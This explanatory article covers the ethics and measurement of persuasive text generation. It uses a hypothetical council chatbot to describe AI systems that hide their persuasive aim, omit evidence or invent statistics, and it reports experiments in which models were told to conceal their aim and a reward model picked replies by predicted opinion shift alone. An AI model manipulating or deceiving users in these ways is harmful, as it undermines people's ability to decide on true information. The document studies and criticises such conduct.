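# Ethics and reliability of persuasive natural language generation systems

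## What persuasive text generation is and how its effects are measured

Persuasive natural language generation is the use of software to write messages or hold conversations that aim to change what people believe or do. It is used in health campaigns, charity appeals, advertising and politics. The wider field, natural language generation (NLG), mostly serves other purposes. *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, Sripada and Robertson, 2011) defines NLG systems as software that produces texts in human languages, often from non-linguistic input. It describes two systems, one that turns numerical weather data into forecasts for oil rigs and one that writes letters encouraging people to stop smoking. Unlike a forecast, which is good if it is accurate and clear, the letter succeeds as persuasion only if it changes what the smoker believes or does, so nobody can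 judge its persuasiveness from the text alone.

Most new persuasive systems run on a large language model (LLM). Its developer first trains it to predict how a text continues, using a large amount of text, often hundreds of billions of words. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to answer a question instead of adding more questions. The organisation that deploys the model, called the operator, steers it with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see.

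Researchers define persuasion in different ways. *Must Read*, a survey of the field by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), takes its working definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who describes persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), drops the word "successful" and counts any intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. The second definition is more useful for experiments, because researchers must be able to report messages that change nobody's mind.

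Some writers use "persuasion" only for fair means of changing minds. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use it for both fair and unfair means. They count rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, as one kind, and manipulation, which they define as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, as another. They use the broad definition because a system told to change minds will probably mix the two, and a one-sided selection of true facts falls somewhere between them.

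Philosophers dispute whether an LLM can intend anything, so Jones and Bergen instead name three causes of persuasive behaviour in a model: persuasive writing in the training text, rewards for persuading in later training, and an instruction in the prompt. When the cause is an instruction, the person who wrote it clearly intended the model to persuade.

A hypothetical city council plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. It puts a chatbot on its website and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to win residents' support for the charge.

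### The parts of a persuasive system

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) presents an automated persuader built without an LLM, with separate components. The system has a goal, which is the claim it tries to get the user to accept, a set of arguments with a record of which ones counter which, and a model of the user's beliefs and concerns. A dialogue engine uses all three to choose the next move.

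Beliefs and concerns call for different replies. One resident may oppose the charge because she wrongly believes it applies at night, and the chatbot can answer her by correcting that mistake. Another may have the facts right but worry most about what the charge would cost his elderly mother's carer, so the chatbot would do better to mention exemptions than cleaner air.

The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) divides text generation into six tasks, from deciding what information to include to combining words into well-formed sentences. A persuasive system can adapt to its reader in any of these tasks.

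The last part is feedback on what worked. *MA²P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this step explicit. Before a conversation begins, the system looks up which broad strategy, such as an appeal to authority, has the most recorded successes in the relevant domain, such as health or finance. One module then infers the listener's beliefs and desires from the conversation so far, a second turns the chosen strategy into a specific step, and a third puts that step into words. If an evaluating module classifies the conversation as a success, the system adds one to the count for that strategy in that domain. A commercial operator could use signals that are easier to collect, and Jones and Bergen mention click-through rates and agreement in conversation.

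### From questionnaire rules to a prompt

STOP, the stop-smoking system of Reiter and his co-authors, had only some of these parts. It got its information about the reader from a four-page multiple-choice questionnaire on the smoker's habits, health and worries, and it chose the letter's content using rules. To develop the rules, the researchers asked health professionals to think aloud while writing letters to real smokers, in 30 sessions covering 24 questionnaires. One doctor remarked that people who have tried to quit before are more likely to succeed in future, so the researchers drafted a rule to include that message in letters to smokers who had made a previous attempt. The finished system used a more detailed rule. If the smoker had once stopped for over a week and the letter had a section on building confidence, that section included a mention of the earlier success. One smoker's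 letter contained the line "You have stopped before for more than a month."

Anyone could trace that sentence to a box on a form. The price was coverage. Smokers differ in more ways than 24 questionnaires can show, and experts differ too. When Reiter, Cawsey and colleagues, in *Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection*, an account of the pilot project, had several experts write to the same smoker, one sent informal encouragement and suggested a walk or a hobby against boredom. Another worked out that her cigarettes cost £1000 a year, went through her symptoms and brought up cancer, which she had not mentioned. No consistent set of rules covered both letters. (In a later clinical trial, STOP's tailored letters did no better than untailored ones.)

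Later researchers built large collections of persuasive conversations. For *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues paired paid online workers, randomly assigned one to be the persuader, and had that person ask the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations, along with questionnaires on each participant's personality, moral outlook, values and way of making decisions. They labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence with ten strategies. Seven are appeals, including logic, emotion, personal stories and "foot-in-the-door", which means starting with a small request. Three are questions, such as whether the other person has children. Appeals to the charity's credibility were the most common by a wide margin. In one exchange, the persuader promised to give and then added that if the partner gave the full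 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less", and both gave 30 cents. The conversations are still used in the system described in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), which picks its replies from them.

Just before chatbots became widespread, *Persuasive Natural Language Generation* (Duerr and Gloor, 2021) reviewed 77 articles and identified 49 "determinants", features of a message that earlier work had linked to persuasion. It groups these under four headings and covers the technical means under a fifth.

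| Category | What it covers | Some of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Making agreement look worthwhile to the reader | Likely outcomes, scarcity, what other people do |
| Linguistic appropriacy | Fitting the language to the reader | Familiar words, intensifiers, open questions |
| Logical argumentation | Connecting claims so that a conclusion seems to follow | Reasons, analogies, favours the reader owes |
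| Trustworthiness | Improving the reader's attitude to the persuader | Authority, empathy, politeness, threats and promises |
| Tools and datasets | Software and text collections for building a system | *Persuasion for Good* |

Duerr and Gloor's list covers what makes a message effective, and none of its 49 entries is whether the message is true. It puts reminders of a debt under logic and threats under trustworthiness, which is odd from an ethical point of view. They assigned responsibility to the human persuader, who would edit and send whatever the software proposed, but nobody does this for a chatbot that talks to thousands of residents at once.

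With an LLM, a few lines of prompt can replace the questionnaire and the rules. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models a political issue, a stance to argue for and one of eight approaches, such as storytelling or presenting facts and evidence. In the simplest version, they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The model supplied the arguments and the wording, and could learn about the participant from what they typed.

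During post-training, the team used feedback from 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by predicting how far each would shift the listener's view. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score. The procedure doesn't require anyone to know why that reply scored best. Bozdag and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for LLMs in general, which handle open-ended topics without hand-made rules but are much harder to interpret and evaluate.

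### How researchers measure the effect

Polling people who used the council's chatbot cannot show whether it persuaded them, because they may have already supported the charge. Similarly, *Persuasion for Good* reports that 54% of the people approached gave money, but it has no comparison group to show how many would have given without anyone trying to persuade them.

A randomised controlled trial can measure how much a persuasive system changes people's opinions. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk with the system (the treatment group) or not (the control group), so that the groups differ on average only in that respect. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after their conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

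The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how LLMs influence views on policy, control participants chatted with a model about travel. This separates the effect of discussing the policy from the effect of chatting with an AI. In a study of a congestion charge, travel would be a poor neutral topic because it is related to the policy, and cooking would be safer.

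Asking the question beforehand makes the estimate more precise. People's opinions on a road charge differ far more than one chat is likely to move them, and knowing where each person started lets the researcher remove most of that variation. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with LLMs, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, which is close to no movement. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested whether people stick to their first answer for the sake of consistency, and found large gains in precision with little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* cautions that this finding rests on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

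In an invented example for the council's chatbot, a thousand residents take part, 500 in each group, and both groups start with average support of 42 out of 100. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 53 and the control group 44.

- The treatment group rose by 11, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion. The effect is 53 − 44 = 9 points.
- Individual answers spread around the average with a standard deviation of 30. In those units the effect is 9 / 30 = 0.30 standard deviations, a form that allows comparison with studies that used other scales.
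- The standard error, the expected size of the chance error in that difference, is 30 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 5.3 to 12.7.
- If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the starting point multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The interval narrows to roughly 6.8 to 11.2.

Researchers usually call the 9 points "percentage points", which can be misread as meaning that 9% of residents changed sides. The figure is an average, so everyone might have moved by 9 points, or fewer than a fifth of them by 50. A study can also sort people into supporters and opponents and report the change in the share of supporters, also in percentage points. For a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an effect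 of 0.36 standard deviations on the scale, and of 21 percentage points when it splits support into yes and no. Anyone comparing two studies has to check what their figures measure first.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Noels and colleagues distinguish direct outcomes (a changed belief, attitude, intention or action) from proxies such as how convincing readers found a message. Readers can find a text convincing without changing their views. Most studies measure outcomes immediately after the conversation, and few follow up weeks later.

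### Three senses of "reliable"

A persuasive system can be reliable in three senses: its claims are true, its effect is repeatable, or it behaves as its operator and its reader may expect. A system can easily be reliable in one sense but not another. For example, the council's chatbot might win support every time by quoting a traffic study that does not exist.

To measure accuracy on a large scale, Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all, and another with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They define a conversation's information density as the number of checkable claims it contains. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which makes them reliable enough for comparing conditions but less so for judging a single claim. A false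 claim may be a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that the model produces with no strategy behind it, or it may result from an instruction or reward that favours deception. Both mislead the user, but they need different fixes.

Repeatability is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain LLM, GPT-5-mini, as a persuader in 35 domains, and its success rate ranged from 17% to 88%. Some of that spread must be chance, because each domain had only about fifteen test cases on average. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the listener and judged the outcome, so the figures may not carry over to people. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter a model's output, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues spread their conversations over eight prompts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026)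 lists repeatability among the principles that trials of AI should meet.

Of the senses of reliability, conduct is the one that experiments measure least well. An operator may expect the chatbot to use approved figures and stay on the subject. A reader may expect a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade to leave opinions alone. *The AI's Poker Face* gives some reason to doubt that it will, because conversations shifted people's views even when the instructions did not ask the model to persuade. The operator's and reader's expectations can also conflict. If a council's system prompt tells the model to pose as a neutral information service, a chatbot that obeys is reliable for the council but not for residents.

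## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose the council does tell its chatbot to pose as a neutral information service. Most people would call that manipulation, but it is hard to say what makes it so. Every fact in the replies may be true, residents remain free to disagree, and the officials may sincerely believe that the charge is good for the city. Philosophers give several answers, and the choice between them matters in practice because a developer who tries to prevent hidden influence will build a different system from one who tries to prevent false claims.

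Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ordinary tactics that are neither, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgement. But not everything in between is manipulation. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, yet doesn't seem like manipulation.

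Three versions of the council's chatbot make the disagreements easier to see.

- The open chatbot begins by stating that the council has asked it to make the case for the charge. It gives the expected fall in traffic, and also the cost to people who have to drive to work.
- The slanted chatbot introduces itself as a general help service. All its facts are true, but they all favour the charge, and it never mentions a study in which city-centre shops lost trade.
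- The fabricating chatbot tells residents that a similar charge elsewhere cut childhood asthma by 40%. No such figure exists.

### Hidden influence, mistakes and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They reason that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it along with everything else, so the decision is still her own. To count as manipulation, the influence must be intentional and covert, and it must exploit a weakness in how the target makes decisions. "Covert" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her decision. The weakness may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the majority, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear. Deception is a special case of manipulation, because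 planting a false belief is one way of influencing someone without her knowledge.

By this test, the open chatbot does not manipulate. The slanted one does, because a resident could check every fact, find them all true and still not notice the slant. It less obviously exploits a weakness, but trust in a source that looks official and neutral seems to qualify as one. The fabricating chatbot manipulates even if it discloses whose side it is on, because the resident doesn't know that the figure is false.

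The main objection is that a lot of manipulation happens openly. People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Klenk adds the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for buyers who know the trick, and the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at a hidden one. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argues instead that only the intention has to be hidden. For example, a woman may see that her brother is nagging her without knowing his real aim.

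Neither reply covers the subscriber who knows exactly what the company is doing and why, and gives up anyway. Defenders of the hidden-influence view could call this pressure rather than manipulation, but their definition would then leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation."

Some researchers who build AI systems still use the hidden-influence view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. This definition fits the slanted chatbot well, but it fits the fabricating chatbot poorly if the council has declared its aim, because only the falsehood is then hidden.

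The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's mind. According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Noggle's 1996 version holds that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. For example, the person might believe something false, want something they have no reason to want, or feel an emotion out of proportion to its cause. Noggle later called the result a "faulty mental state", a phrase that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts in its tests of a Google model.

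The words "what the manipulator takes to be" mean that an official who passes on a wrong figure in good faith manipulates nobody. They also make the slanted chatbot harder to judge. If the officials sincerely think the charge is right, they also think residents would be correct to support it, so they are not trying to cause a mistake about the charge. But they are making residents believe that the chatbot is neutral, which they know to be false. Under Noggle's test, presenting the chatbot as neutral is therefore clearly manipulation, while selecting the facts is manipulation only if the officials mean residents to draw a conclusion that the officials themselves think is wrong, such as that nobody has found any drawbacks.

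Pressure is a problem for this account too, because nagging doesn't trick anyone. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle revises the account to define manipulation by the intention to induce a mistake of any kind. Someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgement has arguably made a mistake, even though nobody deceived her.

The revision still depends on intention, which Klenk thinks is the more serious weakness. Suppose a website owner uses software that shows different designs to different visitors and automatically keeps the one that sells the most. The winning design may trick visitors, even though the owner only wanted sales and never tried to lead anyone into error. A defender of Noggle can look for the intention in whoever built or deployed the system. That works for a fraudster who generates scam messages with an LLM, but not for an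 owner who never saw the winning design.

Klenk's own account does not require an intention to mislead. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of means is "not explained by the aim to reveal reasons" to the person. Such a manipulator uses whatever works best, whether that is a lie or the truth. The aim can also be a function. For example, the "watch next video" button on a video site has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended.

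In 2024, Klenk described models tuned for effective influence as a possible future use. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built a year later closely fits that description, because it picked each reply solely by its predicted effect on the listener's opinion. If the council's system worked that way, even the open chatbot could be suspected of manipulation, since it might mention drawbacks only because balanced-sounding replies had won more support in training. Klenk accepts that two chatbots could then send identical messages while only one of them was manipulating people. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, so software that reads only the text will not reliably tell them apart.

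Klenk also admits that, on this account, every chatbot may be manipulative, because a language model produces text that is likely to come next, and nothing in that process aims at revealing reasons. The word "manipulative" would then no longer separate legitimate systems from illegitimate ones. Klenk suggests comparing the system's actual reply with the one it would have given if its purpose had been to show this reader the reasons. For the slanted chatbot, the difference is easy to identify because the other reply would have mentioned the shops. In harder cases, someone has to decide what revealing reasons requires, and Klenk leaves that question open.

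| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Intended mistake (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aim, balanced facts | No | No | No, unless the system picks facts only for their effect |
| Concealed aim, true but one-sided facts | Yes | Yes for the disguise, doubtful for the facts | Yes |
| Invented statistic, on the council's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
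| Invented statistic, without instructions | No, because nobody intended it | No, because nobody intended it | Yes, if the system picks replies only for their effect |

The accounts disagree most about accidental falsehoods, which are common with language models. The resident ends up with the same false belief about asthma whether or not anyone intended it.

One approach is to count an influence as manipulative if it meets any of several tests. In 2021, Kenton and other AI safety researchers included influence that bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them, arguing that a wider definition leads to safer design. Klenk objects that if any one test wrongly labels an influence manipulative, the whole definition does too. Such a definition also gives designers no single thing to fix. For example, a notice saying "this chatbot argues for the charge" removes the secrecy but does not stop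 the chatbot from guilt-tripping people.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a manipulative output as one likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The output must also do this in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide for herself or the quality of her decision. The definition doesn't mention intention or secrecy, so the accidental asthma figure seems to count as manipulation.

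They then distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning during persuasion, and outcome harm is any bad result of her new belief or action. A system might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and she might go on to develop an eating disorder, which would be outcome harm without process harm. Similarly, the open chatbot could honestly persuade a delivery driver to support a charge that later ruins his business. The slanted chatbot would interfere with how residents made up their minds even if the policy it won support for left everyone better off.

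According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always causes process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They also rank persuasive mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and tactics such as threats and gaslighting rank highest, and cherry-picking is in a middle group. Personalisation ranks lowest because a reason that matters to a particular person may be what she ought to hear. This ranking treats the fabricating chatbot as riskier than the slanted one, which seems right. It is a judgement about priorities, though, and they acknowledge that it is not an exact science.

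Manipulation may not always do process harm. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. If they are right, the "always" rests on a definition and not on experimental evidence. The best reply is probably that bypassing someone's judgement is disrespectful even if it leaves her judgement intact. On this view, process harm is closer to a wrong than to an injury. El-Sayed and colleagues come close to this view when they describe manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, one that always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh.

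### Whether a machine can intend to manipulate

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intention out of their definition of AI persuasion, because a system can change beliefs that nobody meant it to change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced after long conversations with the company's model LaMDA that it was sentient, though Google did not want to persuade him of that. Leaving out intention is a bigger problem when defining manipulation than when defining persuasion, because calling something manipulation is an accusation.

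Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the problem into four dimensions, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chatbot trained on its persuasive success, one arrow runs from the reply to the resident's opinion and another from the opinion to the reward, so the system has an incentive to control that opinion. If an automatic fact-check scores the replies instead, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If people score them, the reward depends on those people's impressions, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

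An incentive to manipulate doesn't by itself prove manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also appear without that incentive, because a model trained on novels and internet arguments will have learned manipulative language by imitation.

To assess intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One set of criteria they review, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The council's chatbot could always have written another reply, and it can observe from the conversation whether the resident changes their mind. Foresight is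 much harder to establish, because nobody can read a language model's expectations directly from its internal workings.

A test of behaviour is more practical. Kenton and colleagues treat something as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. Suppose the asthma figure persuades parents but makes doctors suspicious. If the chatbot keeps inventing it for everyone, the figure may be an error, but if after further training the chatbot uses it only with parents, that looks much more like planning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the same distinction between a chance event and a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. A definition without such a condition would also cover a system that produced a manipulative message once while trying replies at random.

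Covertness is a matter of degree. A resident may not know that she is talking to an AI, what its makers trained it to do, or why it chose these facts. Researchers can't establish whether influence was covert by asking people if they noticed it, because the question encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably requires covertness. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Klenk's subscriber doesn't clearly fit either category. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* more cautiously treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading indicator of manipulation.

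Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Newspapers, neighbours and petrol prices also change residents' opinions, so we can't assume that those opinions would have stayed the same. Even with a good estimate of where opinion would have gone, someone must still judge whether a shift towards supporting the charge was bad for the people who shifted, and supporters and opponents of the charge will disagree about that.

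The training method and system prompt of the council's chatbot would show whether it had an incentive and what the council concealed, but people would still dispute intent and harm even with full access to the system.

### Who is responsible

Attributing intent to a model does not shift the blame onto it. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable those systems become.

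A sensible way to divide responsibility for manipulation is to ask who could have changed its cause. The answer differs across Jones and Bergen's three causes of persuasive behaviour. If the manipulation comes from the prompt, the operator who wrote it is responsible, as the council is for its slanted chatbot. If it comes from a reward for changing minds, responsibility lies with whoever ran the post-training, either the developer or a contractor. If it comes from habits the model picked up from its training text, the developer is responsible, because only the developer could have found and reduced them.

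Responsibility for the accidental asthma figure is harder to assign. The developer knew that its models sometimes invent facts, and the council let residents use one without checking what it wrote, but neither wanted the falsehood. Carroll and colleagues report the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they intend some result and are reckless about how it comes about. A council that tells a model to be as persuasive as possible and never looks at the conversations meets that condition. Klenk similarly regards the owner of the self-adjusting website as acting manipulatively through indifference. Without such a rule, an organisation could escape blame by deliberately not finding out what its system does.

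Klenk also worries about shifting responsibility to the people being manipulated. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the obvious remedy is to train residents to be more alert. The victims would then have to do work that the council could have spared them.

### Deceiving people for their own good

Benevolent deception is easiest to defend when it helps someone quit smoking. A stop-smoking chatbot might get more people to quit if it exaggerated the danger of the next cigarette tenfold. The exaggeration would be a wrong, but one that can be outweighed, and lung cancer is much worse. The smoker may also have said that she wants to stop. Susser and colleagues regard it as plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, but they accept that a greater benefit could justify the harm. Klenk mentions people who might willingly adopt a health assistant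 that uses manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether that would be legitimate.

Supporters sometimes add that neutral presentation is impossible. A surgeon has to mention first either the 90% who survive an operation or the 10% who die, so she may as well choose the order that helps the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

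Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, makes the most detailed case against well-meant manipulation, and does so by examining something milder than a lie. "Rational manipulation" has five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of a true piece of information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
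4. The persuader deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it will mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

If the officials are sincere, the slanted chatbot fits all five, with the council as the persuader and the shop study as the missing evidence. Noggle's test was hard to apply to this selection of facts because the officials think residents will reach the right view. Breakey does not accept their sincerity as an excuse. Residents want to decide on all the evidence they would consider relevant, so they have not consented to the omission, and the method would stop working if they knew about it. The council also treats their reasoning as something to manage when it could have engaged with it, and interferes with their capacity to govern their own lives. If these objections apply to leaving out a true fact, they must apply more clearly to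 inventing a false one.

The fifth condition allows important exceptions. People expect a salesperson or a politician to present one side, and a court tells jurors that it will keep some kinds of evidence from them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that clearly says it is the council's advocate may leave the opposing case to others, provided it does not lie. Lack of time is another excuse, since nobody can mention everything. Breakey notes that this excuse is weaker in long or repeated discussions, so it offers little justification for a chatbot that can talk for hours.

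This argument is strong when the listener has not agreed to the deception. It is weaker for the smoker who tells an app to use any trick it likes, because she has consented in general terms even if she can't consent to each particular lie. But the system may still be wrong about what is good for her. A doctor who shades the truth knows the individual patient, whereas a chatbot would use the same exaggeration on many smokers and might frighten some of them into panic instead of quitting. El-Sayed and colleagues' example of the calorie counter also applies here. The designers would be relying on the average effect, without having told users the risks.

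### How people judge persuasion by machines

Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, put such questions to 124 psychology students in northern Italy. They adapted the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. In the bystander version, a man named Alex could divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track with one. In the footbridge version, he could push a large man into its path. In the catastrophic version, pushing the man would prevent an epidemic that would kill half the world's population.

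In these stories, a voice urges Alex to act, and the students judged whether it was morally acceptable for the speaker to use those words. For half of the students the speaker was a stationmaster, and for the other half it was an intelligent surveillance computer. Each student judged all three situations with four kinds of message. The first was a plain argument. Two others added a sentence to that argument, one saying that Alex would become a hero and the other that he would feel guilty for the rest of his life. The fourth was a lie. On the footbridge, for example, the voice claimed that the man's weight would set off a system that stops the trolley and that he could not die in a fall from that height.

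| Message | Share of answers calling it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Plain argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Argument plus the promise of heroism | 37% |
| Argument plus the threat of guilt | 24% |

Overall, 43% of the answers were favourable. The students' judgements of the computer and the stationmaster did not differ to a statistically significant degree, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 60.

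The guilt message's low score is hard to explain on the hidden-influence view. The sentence added to that message made no false claim about the trolley and concealed nothing, yet it cut acceptance by more than half. The students seem to have objected to the emotional pressure itself, which fits with how people commonly call guilt trips manipulative.

On average, the students accepted lies about as often as arguments, but a further analysis of their answers found a dimension with lies at one end and plain arguments at the other. Some students apparently leaned towards lies and others towards arguments, so truth may still have mattered to them despite the similar averages. The stakes were also extreme, and someone who would tolerate a lie to save five lives, or half of humanity, might not tolerate one about a congestion charge.

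People also judged the persuader differently from someone who acts directly. In earlier surveys that Guerini and colleagues cite, 77% to 90% of people approved of diverting the trolley and 10% to 27% approved of pushing the man. Approval was 47% for urging someone else to divert the trolley and 35% for urging someone else to push the man. Guerini and colleagues suggest that people see a persuader as less responsible for what follows, good or bad. If people judge a stationmaster this way, they may also be lenient toward operators of persuasive chatbots.

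In work published between 2020 and 2023, Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis later studied how ordinary people think about manipulation more generally. According to Klenk, they found that people's judgements of its impact and seriousness depend on context, and that their views sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. These judgements matter for training because one way to make a model less manipulative is to train it on people's labels of its replies. But people have a poor record of noticing manipulation. Klenk adds that a persuasive system could change what its users count as manipulation, in which case their approval would be no evidence that it had treated them fairly.

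## Experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive and how accurate it stays

A message that people rate as fair may still be false, so researchers also have to check its facts. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in what were then the largest experiments on AI persuasion. They randomly varied how chatbots worked, measured how far the chatbots moved opinions on British politics, and fact-checked more than 91,000 conversations. Most of the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also made it less accurate.

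The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and had 76,977 participants in the UK, or 42,357 individuals, since some people joined more than one study. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 707 policy stances, such as cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. One of 19 models, prompted not to reveal this aim, then tried to persuade them. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control groups instead chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home.

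The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on the 100-point scale. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than the message did. Talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, still had between 36% and 42% of its effect a month after the first study.

### Model size, training and instructions

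Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The team measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Across all models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. To isolate the effect of size, they also gave a set of openly available models identical post-training, and among these the gain was 1.8 points.

Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, size made no clear difference to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although outsiders think both are much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6. In a direct comparison across all conditions of the third study, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the team's trend line predicts from a hundredfold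 increase in computation. As far as outsiders know, the two versions differ only in their post-training. OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders can't tell which part of that training made the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, in two ways. First, they trained models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Second, they added the reward model that picks among draft replies. To build it, they cut past conversations short after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive effect from each shortened version. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message, to keep it from fitting quirks in the data.

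Suppose a resident tells the council's chatbot that the congestion charge will hurt her mother's carer. The chatbot drafts twelve replies. One describes an exemption for carers, another cites a fall in asthma, and a third expresses sympathy and asks a question. The reward model predicts a shift of 9 points for the first, 7 for the second and 4 for the third, so the resident sees only the first. The score doesn't depend on whether the exemption exists. The chatbot repeats the procedure when she answers.

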